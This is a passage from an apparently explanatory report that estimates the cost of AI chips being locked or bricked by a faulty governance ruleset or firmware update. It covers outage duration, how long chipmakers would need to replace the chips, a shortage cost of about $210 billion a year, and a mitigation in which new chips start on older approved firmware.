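| Rent | $3 an hour | Assumed, with a rough check against OpenAI's budget |
| Value of the most valuable work | $30 an hour | Invented |

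By contrast, grid operators measured the falls in demand in Virginia, and the companies reported on their status pages how long the AI outages lasted. The value of an hour's work to users matters most, but no comparable measurement of it exists.

The length of the outage is also uncertain. A corrected ruleset might unlock every chip in a few hours. If remote repair failed and 200 technicians had to visit the servers in person, a million chips could take about 20 days, so a month-long outage is quite plausible for eight million locked chips.

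### Replacing bricked chips

If the chips were bricked, the outage would last until manufacturers could replace them. Voronoi's figures imply that the main chipmakers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, if all new chips went to replacements, replacing 1.6 million would take about 32 days, and replacing eight million would take more than five months. If owners needed Nvidia chips to run their software, replacing eight million from Nvidia's output alone would take about eight months. Installation would add weeks or months, according to Epoch AI.

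Chipmakers have increased their output since then, but the fleet has grown too. Buyers would already have plans for the new chips, so sending them to the owners of bricked chips would move the shortage to other customers without ending it. Unless factories could produce more than they had planned, the world would remain eight million H100-equivalents short for as long as the lost chips would have lasted. At $3 an hour for each H100-equivalent, the shortage would cost about $210 billion a year, compared with $17 billion for locking the same chips for a month.

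Chips awaiting installation could replace some of those lost. At the end of 2025, the gap between chips sold and chips running was about 4 million H100-equivalents, enough to replace half of the eight million lost. But their owners would have to agree to share them, and a new chip that downloaded the latest firmware when it first started might load the same faulty update. An authority could avoid this by letting new chips start on an older approved version until the latest one had proved reliable in service.
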